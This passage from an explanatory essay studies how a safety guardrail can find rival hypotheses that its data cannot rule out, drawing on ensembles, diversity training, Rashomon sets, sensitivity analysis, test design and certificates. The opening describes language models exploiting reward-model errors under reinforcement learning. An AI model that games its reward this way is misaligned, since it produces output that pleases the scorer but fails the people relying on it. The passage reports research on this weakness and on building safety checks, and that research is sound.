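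Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries that scored higher on a reward model. As training went on, different reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the summaries, especially when little kept the language model close to its starting point. The reward models had agreed on the data people collected, but training moved the summaries away from those data.

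One remedy is to combine several reward models, so that an answer must satisfy all or most of them. Groups of five were more robust than single models, and groups whose members had different pretraining did best. But some errors survived because every member shared them. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused stock formats. Taking the lowest of the five scores, the most cautious way to combine them, did worse overall than taking the mean or median. This is a mild reason for caution about the credible set, where decisions also follow the most pessimistic member, though the aim here was to produce good answers rather than prevent rare harm.

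*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of both results. If the reward models' errors are independent and average to zero, combining more reward models brings the trained language model closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If the reward models share a bias, the trained language model still converges, but to one optimized for their biased average, so adding more reward models makes the result more stable but not more correct. Hypotheses that all lack R share a bias in this way.

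### From trained copies to a guardrail's hypotheses

These numbers measure how often particular networks differ, or how much their accuracy varies, on inputs that researchers chose to find differences. They are not the probability that a guardrail will misjudge a new action. Pixelating a photograph is also a milder change than taking a new action, because the right answer stays the same, while opening both valves may change the right answer. The gene pairs are the closest match, but those models are trained to predict an average response, not the chance of a disaster.

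The copies are also not observationally equivalent in the strict sense, unlike S and R, which no number of single openings can distinguish. Two copies of the image classifier scored the same on average but disagreed on about 16 percent of ordinary test photographs, so more labelled photographs could in principle tell them apart.

The measured disagreement understates the number of rival models in one respect, because changing a random seed explores only a small part of what would fit. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative for this reason. All 50 classifiers had the same design and training data. Changing the context length of the orbit network produced a difference that changing its seed might never have revealed. Training models to disagree can expose other differences.

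In another respect it overstates the danger, because a guardrail that keeps several hypotheses can treat their disagreement as a warning. The only errors that give no warning are those that every hypothesis shares. Such errors are rarely counted, but the experiment with 100 copies of BERT did count them. On the usual test of 9,815 examples, all 100 copies were wrong on 526, or about 5 percent. A typical copy was wrong on about 16 percent, so roughly a third of its mistakes were shared by all 100. Copies with different pretraining would share fewer errors, and some of the 526 examples probably have wrong labels, as McCoy and colleagues point out. But on the others, an operator who compared all 100 answers would have seen no sign that they were wrong.

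## Can a missing rival be found by searching for it before acting?

The 100 copies of BERT were not trained to differ from one another, and they shared about a third of their mistakes. An engineer can deliberately look for disagreements that the data leave unresolved, without running a new experiment. They can train models to disagree, list every model that fits the data, imagine an accident and work backwards to its cause, or calculate how strong an overlooked cause would have to be to change the forecast.

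### Training models to disagree

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several image classifiers at once and penalised them for relying on the same parts of an image. They measured this reliance with the input gradient, which records how much a model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training minimised the sum of three terms:

prediction error + λ<sub>1</sub> × overlap + λ<sub>2</sub> × unnaturalness

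The overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, averaged over all pairs. It is 1 if two models respond to the same changes and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. The last term penalises sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. Without it, each model could keep the overlap low by relying on a few stray pixels. The method needs unlabelled images to learn what natural changes look like, ideally images of the kind the models will be used on.

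The main test used collages of four small pictures. In the training data, all four always predicted the same label, so a model could learn to use any of them. In each of four test sets, only one picture still predicted the label.

| Picture that still predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse models | Training on the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
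| House number | About 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Garment | About 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | About 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training produced a model that used only the handwritten digit. Together, the diverse models used all four pictures, but Teney and colleagues picked the best model for each test set using that set's labels. The table therefore shows that a good model was among the eight, but not that an engineer could have recognised it without those labels. The same limit applies to their test on tissue slides from a hospital not included in the training data, where the best model's accuracy rose from 68.4 to 82.5 percent.

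Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compared predictions instead of gradients. Suppose every labelled photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier could recognise the animal and another the background, and both would be perfect on those photographs. Lee and colleagues give one network several output layers, called heads, and train it on the labelled photographs plus unlabelled ones from the new conditions, which may include cows on sand. The objective is

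Σ<sub>i</sub> L(f<sub>i</sub>) + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> I(f<sub>i</sub>, f<sub>j</sub>) + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> R(f<sub>i</sub>)

Here L is a head's error on the labelled data, and I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. The term R(f<sub>i</sub>) stops a head from making the same prediction for every input. Lee and colleagues did not reward opposite predictions, because a head that always reverses another's prediction uses the same feature.

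In one test by Lee and colleagues, the training photographs showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. An ensemble of two ordinary networks got 34.8 percent right on the hardest combination of bird and background, while the better of two diverse heads got 82.4 percent. The researchers identified the better head by looking up the labels of 16 photographs on which the heads disagreed most.

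At the plant, the inputs would be the log and a list of untried actions, without outcomes. If the network can represent an interaction between valves, one head could end up close to S and the other close to R. The list has to be varied, because if the double opening is its only entry, the mutual information is zero whatever the heads predict, and that term does nothing to separate them. D-BAT, a similar method by Pagliardini and colleagues, rewards opposite predictions directly and would work on a single action. But it would produce a disagreement about almost any action whose outcome the log doesn't determine, including opening valve A on a public holiday, so the disagreement is no evidence that the rival is plausible.

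Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature was always wrong on the unlabelled data, and Lee and colleagues' method worked best when that feature was right half the time. When the unlabelled data suited a method less well, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully help. To choose the right method, the plant's engineer would need to know how often S fails on untried actions, which the search was supposed to reveal.

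Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, including Teney, studied classifiers that adapt to unlabelled new images by becoming more confident in their answers (*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, 2026). Five runs with different random seeds ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent. Keeping several adapted versions separate and combining their answers improved results by 1 to 4 percent.

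Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, penalised breast cancer models for treating the same genes as important. Nine genes were in the top 25 of all ten of their ordinary models, but three models trained to differ had no top genes in common and were about as accurate. They suggest repeating the process until the fit gets worse, which they take as a sign that the search has found most workable solutions. This is too optimistic, because a worse fit shows at most that this kind of network can't fit the data as well with another new list of genes. They also did not test whether the three models disagree about new patients.

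Other methods use disagreement only to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a network whose heads learn to agree on clean images and disagree on blurred ones. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) starts from a trained network, changes one layer at random, and adjusts the next layer so that the output on familiar data stays nearly the same. Repeating this produces models that can disagree on unfamiliar data. A guardrail could use such methods to flag the double opening, but it would probably flag the holiday too.

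### Listing every model that fits

Training for disagreement gives the engineer a few examples of what the data allow. A more thorough approach is to list all the models that fit nearly as well as the best one and read off the range of their forecasts. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a tolerance ε, it contains every model f in a chosen class whose loss satisfies

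L(f) ≤ L(f<sub>best</sub>) + ε

Statisticians use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where members of the set give conflicting predictions for the same input. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Fisher and colleagues formalised the set in 2018, and Semenova and colleagues showed in 2022 that such sets are large in practice.

Suppose the one burst in the plant's log happened with valve A open, and the engineer keeps every model that gives the log at least a seventh of the probability that the best model gives it. The range of forecasts for opening both valves together then depends mostly on which class of models the engineer chose.

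| Class of models | Forecast risk of a burst with both valves open |
|---|---|
| The risks of the two valves add up | 0.01% to 0.9% |
| Each combination of valves has its own risk | 0% to 100% |

As before, the additive assumption gets its narrow range by excluding R, and the broader class, which contains R, only reproduces Manski's bound.

The Rashomon set has one advantage over the credible set, which is that it ignores the prior. R fits exactly as well as S, so if the class contains both, R belongs to the set at any tolerance, even when its prior probability is ten bits lower. Unfortunately, the set also includes implausible hypotheses that fit equally well, such as one that pipes burst on public holidays, if the class contains them.

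Listing every explanation that fits the data is feasible only for simple classes, such as short logical rules. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for six yeast genes, using data on whether the yeast survived the loss of each gene alone and of seven pairs. The number of rules that fitted fell as they added results for pairs. The largest drop came from a pair whose joint loss kills the yeast although it survives either loss alone, the same pattern as R. Before they added that result, rules that predicted death and rules that predicted survival fitted equally well.

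### Starting from the accident

Most models on such a list have no bearing on whether the pipe bursts. Bengio proposes to begin with the harm: assume that the action ended badly, and look for a hypothesis that explains the harm and still fits the data. A neural network would sample hypotheses from

P(H | harm, a, D) ∝ P(H | D) × P(harm | H, a)

where a is the proposed action and D is the data. The first factor on the right is the ordinary posterior, and the second favours hypotheses that predict harm.

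Assuming the harm occurs before sampling hypotheses can greatly shorten the search. When R starts ten bits behind S, an ordinary sampler needs about 3,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of drawing R. If a burst is assumed, R's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and S's by 0.001, so R makes up about 47 percent of the draws and five draws give the same chance. The guardrail still needs a test of whether R is probable enough to matter. Bengio would reject the action if the joint probability of some hypothesis and the harm exceeds a threshold. For R and a burst, that probability is 0.0009, so a threshold of 0.001 would let the action through.

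The search also cannot produce a hypothesis to which the network gives zero probability, since zero times 0.9 is zero. Bengio points out that the same network supplies both the ordinary posterior and the harm-directed samples, so both miss the same hypotheses. One of his remedies is to also train the network on hypotheses from a second, more exploratory sampler.

Another option is to have the network read the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have also missed. Published theories would also get a higher prior, because a reference to a paper is shorter than a full statement of its theory. If an incident report from another plant describes two flows reacting, R may start much less than ten bits behind. Reading the literature would help in cases like the heart drugs in CAST, where the right explanation had already been published, but not in Stanford's cases, where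 nobody had thought of it.

Bengio also describes an approach that his collaborator David Dalrymple wants to explore, in which a network constructs a mathematical proof that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold. Such a proof would show that the search hadn't missed one, but only among hypotheses that the formal language can express.

### Language models as a source of rivals

People already work backwards from harm in a pre-mortem, where a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists possible reasons. Getting such a list from a language model takes little effort, and several groups have tested how well these models propose hypotheses.

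In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from research papers, investigation reports and similar documents, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models for hypotheses. A language model then judged the answers in pairs, including unlabeled hypotheses taken from the original documents. Three models ranked above these expert hypotheses overall, but only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in safety investigations. The result is encouraging, but the judge rated qualities such as breadth and grounding in the evidence, not whether the hypotheses included the true cause.

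Chen and colleagues measured what share of the valid answers models find, using puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. In two puzzles with 125 and 160 valid answers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 gave only valid answers but found just 58 to 79 percent of the full set. Drawing from the valid answers at random with replacement, as many times as there are answers, would find about 63 percent. In a harder task, none of seven models found any valid rule with more than three logical operators. When the researchers asked for rules of a given complexity, the best model found 17 percent of these more complex rules, but some models did worse overall. Tripling the number of attempts did not reliably help either.

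These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. But a preference for simple answers is a serious weakness here, because R is S with an extra clause. In the yeast example, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every valid rule, but there were probably only seven to find, since all the scores in that test are multiples of one seventh.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to say in advance which factual questions a forecast would depend on, for instance a forecast of whether an airline would go bankrupt. They then compared many separate forecasts of the same event and extracted the questions on which the forecasts differed. The two lists overlapped less than two lists drawn at random from the pooled questions would. This result is less bad for the models than it sounds, because drawing at random from one pool makes the lists similar by construction,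 and the examples suggest that the questions named in advance were broader.

Still, comparing forecasts revealed many questions that the models had not named. In basketball games, the typical number of distinct questions grew from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and showed no sign of levelling off. But this comparison would never reveal the question of whether the valves interact if all the forecasts were based on the same assumed answer.

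Evidence on pre-mortems is mixed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that a prompt combining imagined scenarios with a pre-mortem did not significantly change forecasting accuracy. But average accuracy is a poor measure of a search for rare disasters. *SIMMER* (2026) instead counts failures in plans. Prompting GPT-5.4 to check for delayed and irreversible failures before planning reduced irreversible failures from 0.55 to about 0.37 per plan. The prompt added checks but no new data, so it probably prevented only failures that the model could already predict.

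Someone also has to decide which of the proposed accidents to take seriously. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes using language models to write possible aviation accidents, then scoring their plausibility by how often the contributing factors occurred together in the past. R would score badly, since the log contains no case with both valves open. The paper proposes adding knowledge of causes to the score. *PreFlect* (2026) describes agents that check their plans against errors from their own past tasks. This helps with repeated mistakes but, like the score, is weak on new ones.

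### How strong would an unseen cause have to be?

An analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unseen cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, without first having to think of the rival explanation.

A well-known early use came in the dispute about smoking, after the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that genes might influence both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer, a hidden cause that explained all of it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among other people. Nobody had found a cause with a difference close to that large.

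VanderWeele and Ding (2017) turned this reasoning into a single number, the E-value, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. Suppose that people who take a drug are twice as likely to develop a disease, a risk ratio of 2. An unseen cause is x times as common among people who take the drug, and it multiplies the risk of the disease by y. If the drug itself does nothing, this cause can produce a risk ratio of at most

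xy / (x + y − 1)

The E-value is the strength needed when x and y are equal. Setting x<sup>2</sup> / (2x − 1) equal to 2 gives x<sup>2</sup> − 4x + 2 = 0, so x = 2 + √2, or about 3.4. For any risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A cause cannot explain the whole association if x and y are both below 3.4. If one is below 3.4, the other has to be above it. For example, a cause that is 2.5 times as common among people who take the drug would have to multiply the risk by at least six.

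An estimate can have a high E-value and still be wrong. In the Facebook study, the median lift in purchases estimated by machine learning was 24 percent, a risk ratio of 1.24, which gives an E-value of about 1.8. Matching similar users gave a lift of 64 percent and an E-value of about 2.7. The matching estimate looks harder to explain away, but it was further from the 5 percent lift found in the experiments. An analyst has to judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible, and here it was, given how Facebook selects its audience.

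### Choosing what to vary

Franks, D'Amour and Feller (2020), in *Flexible Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies Without Observable Implications*, argue that changing a sensitivity parameter should not change the model's fit to the data. In D'Amour's hospital example, the records require 4b + g = 4, where b is each drug's effect on a patient's stay and g is the direct effect of illness, so b = 1 − g/4. The analyst can vary g, let b and the noise variance s² adjust, and get the same fit each time. If doctors judge that g is between 2 and 6 days, b is between −0.5 and 0.5.

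Now suppose the analyst fixes s² at 12 for convenience. The model then fits the records only if b is 0 or 2. This arbitrary choice of s² rules out the values in between, although the data seem to have done so. Franks and colleagues' requirement prevents this mistake by keeping what the data show separate from what the analyst assumes.

The analyst still has to decide how far to vary the parameter. In Bareinboim and colleagues' drug example, 74 percent of the treated patients survived. One of Franks and colleagues' methods amounts to assuming that the untreated patients' odds of survival, had they taken the drug, would differ from the treated patients' odds by some factor. An analyst who allowed a factor of up to ten in either direction would conclude that 37 to 90 percent of patients would survive if everyone took the drug. The true figure was 25 percent, which corresponds to a factor of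 roughly 50.

The plant cannot use an E-value for the double opening, because an E-value is calculated from an observed association and the log has no record of both valves open. An E-value also concerns hidden common causes, whereas R is an interaction between two known causes. The plant can instead vary k, the factor by which opening both valves multiplies the risk of a burst. Changing k does not affect the fit to the log, as Franks and colleagues require. If the plant forecasts a risk of 0.1 percent and accepts up to 1 percent, opening both valves is safe as long as k is no more than 10, but under R it is 900.

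### Comparing the searches at the plant

A useful search would find R without also raising an alarm about every harmless novelty, such as opening valve A on a public holiday.

| Search | When it finds R | When it also flags the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to disagree | The network can represent an interaction, and the list of new actions includes double openings | The network uses the date, and the list includes holidays |
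| Listing every model that fits | The class of models includes interactions | The class lets the risk depend on the date |
| Working back from harm | The sampler gives R some probability | The sampler gives some probability to a hypothesis that links holidays to bursts |
| Sensitivity analysis | Never, but it shows how strong an interaction would matter | The analyst chooses to vary the effect of the date |

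Working back from harm handles the holiday explanation best because it uses the prior, and a sensible prior gives little weight to a link between holidays and bursts. The same prior can hide R if it gives R too little weight. Listing the models that fit keeps R however low its prior weight, but it also treats the holiday explanation as equal to the others. All three searches for explicit models can find only what the network, the model class or the language can express. Sensitivity analysis covers interactions that nobody has described, but someone has to suspect that the valves might interact before varying k, and then judge whether a factor of 10 is plausible.

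That factor can make the other searches easier. It is hard to list everything that might be wrong with a model of the plant, but much easier to ask a chemist or a language model what could make two open valves more than ten times as dangerous as one. A reaction between the two flows is an obvious answer, though searching the same log can't show whether these flows react.

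## Which tests separate explanations that fit the same data?

A chemist could mix a little of each of the two flows in a flask to see whether they react. This would be a separating test, an experiment or observation for which two surviving hypotheses predict different results. Statisticians have studied how to choose such tests since the 1960s, mostly for experimenters who already know which hypotheses they want to compare.

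### Testing where models disagree most

Hunter and Reiner proposed the first recorded rule in 1965, according to *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022). As *Robust Discrimination Designs* describes it, the experimenter fits both models to the data so far and takes the next measurement at the point x that maximises

[η<sub>1</sub>(x) − η<sub>2</sub>(x)]<sup>2</sup>

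where η<sub>1</sub>(x) and η<sub>2</sub>(x) are the two models' predictions. At the plant, x is a choice of valves and each model predicts the probability of a burst. S and R make the same prediction for a single opening, so the squared difference is zero. For the double opening it is about 0.81, so the rule recommends opening both valves.

This rule treats all measurements as equally precise, but a two-degree gap between predictions is easy to detect with a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree and very hard to detect with one accurate to ten degrees. Box and Hill therefore measured disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which accounts for noise and is the same measure of evidence per record used for the valve log. Their method can also compare more than two models. If R is true, one joint opening provides an average of 5.9 nats of evidence against S, compared with the earlier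 figure of 2.3 nats against R if S is true.

A model with adjustable parameters can sometimes adapt to a new result that should have counted against it. Atkinson and Fedorov allowed for this in 1975 with the T-criterion. The experimenter assumes that one model is true and gives the other every chance to fit. A design ξ assigns a share ξ<sub>i</sub> of the measurements to each point x<sub>i</sub>, and its score is

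T(ξ) = min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> ξ<sub>i</sub> [η<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) − η<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, θ)]<sup>2</sup>

where θ stands for the rival's parameters. The best design has the highest score, so it leaves the largest gap after the rival has adjusted as well as it can. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) adds that such a design gives the standard likelihood ratio test the most power to detect small departures from the rival.

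Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the pressure lost in a pipe grows with the square of the flow or linearly. If the square law is true, flows of 0, 1 and 2 units lose 0, 1 and 4 units of pressure. Each choice of measurements can be scored by the average squared error of the straight line that fits them best, with a higher score separating the two explanations better. Measuring only at 0 and 2 scores zero because a straight line passes through both points, even though they are far apart. Dividing the measurements equally among the three flows scores 0.22. The best design puts half of them at 1 and a quarter at each end, which scores 0.25 because the best line then misses every reading by half a unit.

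To calculate the score, the experimenter needs the parameters of the true model, which are usually unknown before the experiment. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) notes that Atkinson and Fedorov already proposed versions that average over the possible parameter values or use the worst case. For the valves, it matters more that the criteria measure how informative a test is but not how much damage it could do, and that they compare only the models the experimenter supplies.

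### A floor under the error

Khanzadeh and colleagues, whose count of the rules that fit a data set came up earlier, also studied how to test those rules. They measure a model's error by its interventional risk, the share of permitted interventions for which it predicts the wrong result. They prove that for any method that learns only from past data,

worst-case expected risk ≥ ½ × largest disagreement

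Two hypotheses can fit the same data but make different predictions for some share of the permitted interventions. The largest disagreement is the highest such share for any pair of hypotheses that fit the data. More data of the same kind cannot reduce the largest disagreement if the two hypotheses that produce it differ only in situations that never occur in the data.

Suppose the plant is considering ten untried actions, and S and R disagree only about opening both valves, which always bursts the pipe under R and never does under S. The largest disagreement is then 10 percent, so the floor is 5 percent. An engineer who always relies on S makes no errors if S is true but gets 10 percent of the actions wrong if R is true. Tossing a coin to choose between S and R gives an expected error of 5 percent in both cases. No method can do better in both, because the log is the same whether S or R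 is true, and any change that brings the answers closer to one hypothesis takes them further from the other.

The floor is a worst case and doesn't account for how plausible the hypotheses are. An engineer with good reasons to believe S can expect to do much better than 5 percent, but those reasons have to come from outside the log.

### Interventional Separation Selection

Khanzadeh and colleagues' remedy is a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS). The tester starts with a list of every candidate explanation that fits the data and a list of permitted interventions. Each intervention has a penalty that grows with how far it moves the system from its observed state, and the tester sets a limit on the penalty.

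1. Look for interventions within the limit on which at least two surviving candidates predict different results.
2. If there are any, carry out the cheapest one and observe the result.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different result, and return to step 1.
4. If no such intervention remains, stop and issue a certificate for the predictions that the survivors share.

If the true explanation was among the original candidates, the certificate guarantees that every surviving explanation correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention within the cost limit, including those nobody carried out. No test can eliminate the true explanation, because it predicts every result correctly, so when all the survivors make the same predictions, those predictions are correct. The tester can check that the survivors agree without knowing which of them is true.

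The remaining hypotheses may still predict different results for interventions above the cost limit. They may also describe different mechanisms, as long as the difference never affects a result that the tester can observe within the limit. In a noisy system, a true hypothesis can fit the data slightly worse than a false one, so Khanzadeh and colleagues keep every candidate that fits nearly as well as the best. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent.

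The most important difference between ISS and the older designs is when they stop. ISS stops when no test within the limit could separate the remaining explanations, whereas an experimenter who stops when the money runs out knows only that the tests so far have not separated them. In one set of experiments, Khanzadeh and colleagues replaced the cheapest-test rule with one that picks the most informative test per unit of cost, as in Bayesian experimental design. This changed neither the total cost nor the reliability of the certificates.

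It can be hard to establish that no separating test remains. Even for simple yes-or-no models, deciding whether one exists within a given cost is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The tester also has to consider every explanation that fits the data. Khanzadeh and colleagues point out that checking only a sample of them cannot certify that no separating test remains. This is a serious obstacle for a guardrail that samples its hypotheses with a neural network.

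### Coloured digits

They tested the procedure on image classifiers. Each image contains three handwritten digits, which are a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one, and the task is to classify the selected digit as large or not. The digits are also coloured. In the ordinary images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every answer right by using either shape or colour.

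Khanzadeh and colleagues first trained standard networks on up to 60,000 of these images, and the networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, changing its colour or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer on 26 percent of the edits. A rule based only on colour differs from it equally often, so the networks had evidently learned to use colour.

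| Digits with a random colour in training | Errors on held-out images, 60,000 training images | Errors on edits, 1,000 training images | Errors on edits, 60,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 26.1% | 13.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4% | 22.6% | 3.2% |

The first row shows the floor, since sixty times as much data made no difference. The other rows show that a few exceptions can make more data useful. The network that scored best on held-out images scored worst on edits, because colour was never misleading in the training or test images.

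The researchers then used ISS to work out what a second set of networks relied on. They designed these networks so that a single internal number, called a percept, represents what the network detects about each digit. The candidates were all the ways the percepts could depend on shape and colour, given 3,000 ordinary images. ISS had to predict each network's output probability to within 0.05 for every permitted edit of a given image.

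When only modest changes of colour were allowed, ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify the results of about 212 edits. Choosing at random among separating edits took about a third more edits than ISS, and choosing at random among all permitted edits took more than eight times as many. The true explanation was among the candidates for 96 percent of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct in 1,728 runs across several settings. For the other images, 12 percent of the certificates were wrong.

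In a simpler version, the ink was either pure red or pure green, and 64 candidates fitted the data. ISS took at most six tests to certify edits of up to two features. No method can guarantee fewer, because each test has two possible results, so five tests can distinguish at most 32 candidates.

These are good results for a small, well-defined problem, but each certificate covers edits of only one image. The candidates could also describe the networks so exactly because the researchers had built them that way. In an ordinary network, someone would first have to find out which internal quantities correspond to the digits.

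### When every candidate shares a false assumption

Khanzadeh and colleagues also built three networks that no candidate described correctly. According to every candidate, the pointer's percept determines whether the network uses the left or right digit. In these networks, a separate component determined this instead, and the percept had no effect on the output. The component and the percept agreed on all the ordinary images, so the candidates still fitted the data perfectly.

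The certificates were correct when the tester could only edit images, because the candidates still predicted what the networks would do. False certificates appeared when the tester could also change the pointer's percept directly. Every candidate predicted that this would switch the network from one digit to the other, but the change had no effect. At the larger cost limit, 97 percent of the runs ended with a false certificate and no sign of an error.

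The failure occurs because ISS chooses interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they all agreed about the effect of the pointer's percept. It did sometimes change the percept to get evidence about another digit. In one run of the simpler version, the output stayed the same because the percept had no effect, but ISS wrongly counted this as evidence about the left digit. The tests then eliminated candidates that should have been kept, and the remaining ones agreed on a false account.

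To catch such failures, Khanzadeh and colleagues added a validation phase. After ISS had issued a certificate, they randomly chose up to twenty permitted interventions and compared the results with the survivors' predictions. This exposed 69 percent of the false certificates, probably 20 out of 29, in only 30 runs. In the simpler version, with 500 runs, the same check exposed 93 percent.

Testing at random from the start did better, eliminating every candidate in 97 percent of the 30 runs, but it took about three times as much testing as ISS on these networks. On networks that the candidates described correctly, so there was no error to find, it took nearly fifty times as much.

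### Random tests and unknown rivals

The plant has the same problem in its simplest form when R is missing and S is the only candidate. There is no disagreement to test, so ISS would stop before the first test and certify the double opening as safe. Choosing untried actions at random might lead to a test of the double opening, even though nobody had a reason to suspect it.

The number of random tests needed to find a model's errors depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong about a share ρ of the permitted actions, n independent random tests all miss the errors with probability (1 − ρ)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of 5 percent and twenty tests, that probability is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36.

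| Share of actions the model gets wrong | Chance that 20 random tests all miss | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The table applies when one test is enough to reveal an error, as it was for the networks. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a tester may have to repeat each test. Random testing is a reasonable way to find a false assumption that affects many actions, such as the one about the pointer's percept, but a poor way to find one bad combination among thousands.

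Testers are more likely to find a harmful action if they sample from the actions that somebody is likely to take. In the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 possible actions, the guardrail allowed 960, including ten harmful ones that were all among the 60 the model rated highest. Twenty tests drawn from the 960 would miss all ten 81 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for twenty drawn from the top 60.

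But those twenty tests would include three harmful actions on average. Khanzadeh and colleagues could run as many interventions as they liked because a wrong prediction about a digit hurts nobody, whereas at the plant, the test that exposes the missing hypothesis also bursts the pipe. Random tests are most useful where a mistake does little harm, for example on a copy of the system. How well the result applies to the original then depends on how closely the copy resembles it.

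### Inspections and negative controls

An inspection can sometimes replace a dangerous test. Suppose a tank stays full if at least one of ten pumps is running, or if an underground spring feeds it. All ten pumps are running and the tank is full. To find out by experiment whether there is a spring, an engineer has to stop all ten pumps, because the tank stays full either way until the last one stops. Looking for the spring settles the question with every pump still running. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how many interventions an inspection can replace, since the same construction works for any number of pumps.

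Inspection works here because the hypotheses disagree about a fact that already exists. S and R instead disagree about how the flows behave together, so inspecting the valves would help only if it revealed something about the mechanism, such as which chemicals the pipes carry.

Researchers who suspect a hidden common cause can use a negative control, which is an outcome that the suspected cause would affect but the action could not. For instance, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found in 2006 that older Americans who had received a flu vaccine were less likely to die even before the flu season began. The vaccine could not yet have been protecting them from flu, so the difference suggested that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. The check on the job-training estimates likewise applied each method to earnings from before the training.

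A negative control could also separate the three hypotheses about D'Amour's hospital, which give different values for g, the number of days that a unit of illness adds to a patient's stay. Suppose the hospital asks patients how many days they spent in bed at home before admission, and each unit of illness adds g days to that period too. Drugs given in the hospital can't have affected that number of days, so its covariance with the dose of any drug is g.

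| Hypothesis | Covariance of a drug's dose with days in bed before admission |
|---|---|
| The drugs harm | 0 |
| The drugs do nothing | 4 |
| The drugs help | 6 |

The hospital can learn which hypothesis is right without changing anybody's treatment, but it has to assume that illness affects days at home and days in hospital equally. If illness added only two thirds as many days at home as in hospital, and the drugs helped, the hospital would find a covariance of 4 and wrongly conclude that the drugs do nothing. Neither a negative control nor an E-value helps with the two valves, because the question there isn't about a hidden common cause.

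### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

The action people are worried about has sometimes already happened in nature. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One proposed mechanism involves strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Others involve black holes or a change in the state of empty space.

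The standard reply is that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it. Unlike tests chosen from known disagreements between explanations, this kind of evidence counts against any mechanism that would work the same way on the Moon and in a collider, including ones nobody has thought of.

The Moon's survival under cosmic rays is not evidence against a danger that depends on how cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions. A cosmic ray hits matter at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and is less likely to interact with anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave slow remnants. The hypothesis that only slow strangelets are dangerous therefore fits the Moon's survival but predicts that a collider would cause disaster on Earth.

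Physicists answered this with a better-matched natural experiment. As Ord and colleagues recount, Dar, De Rujula and colleagues (1999) considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy those stars, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how common such strangelets can be. The researchers concluded that the chance of the collider at Brookhaven in New York causing a catastrophe was less than 2 in a billion per year.

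Ord and colleagues object that such a figure is conditional on the argument being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

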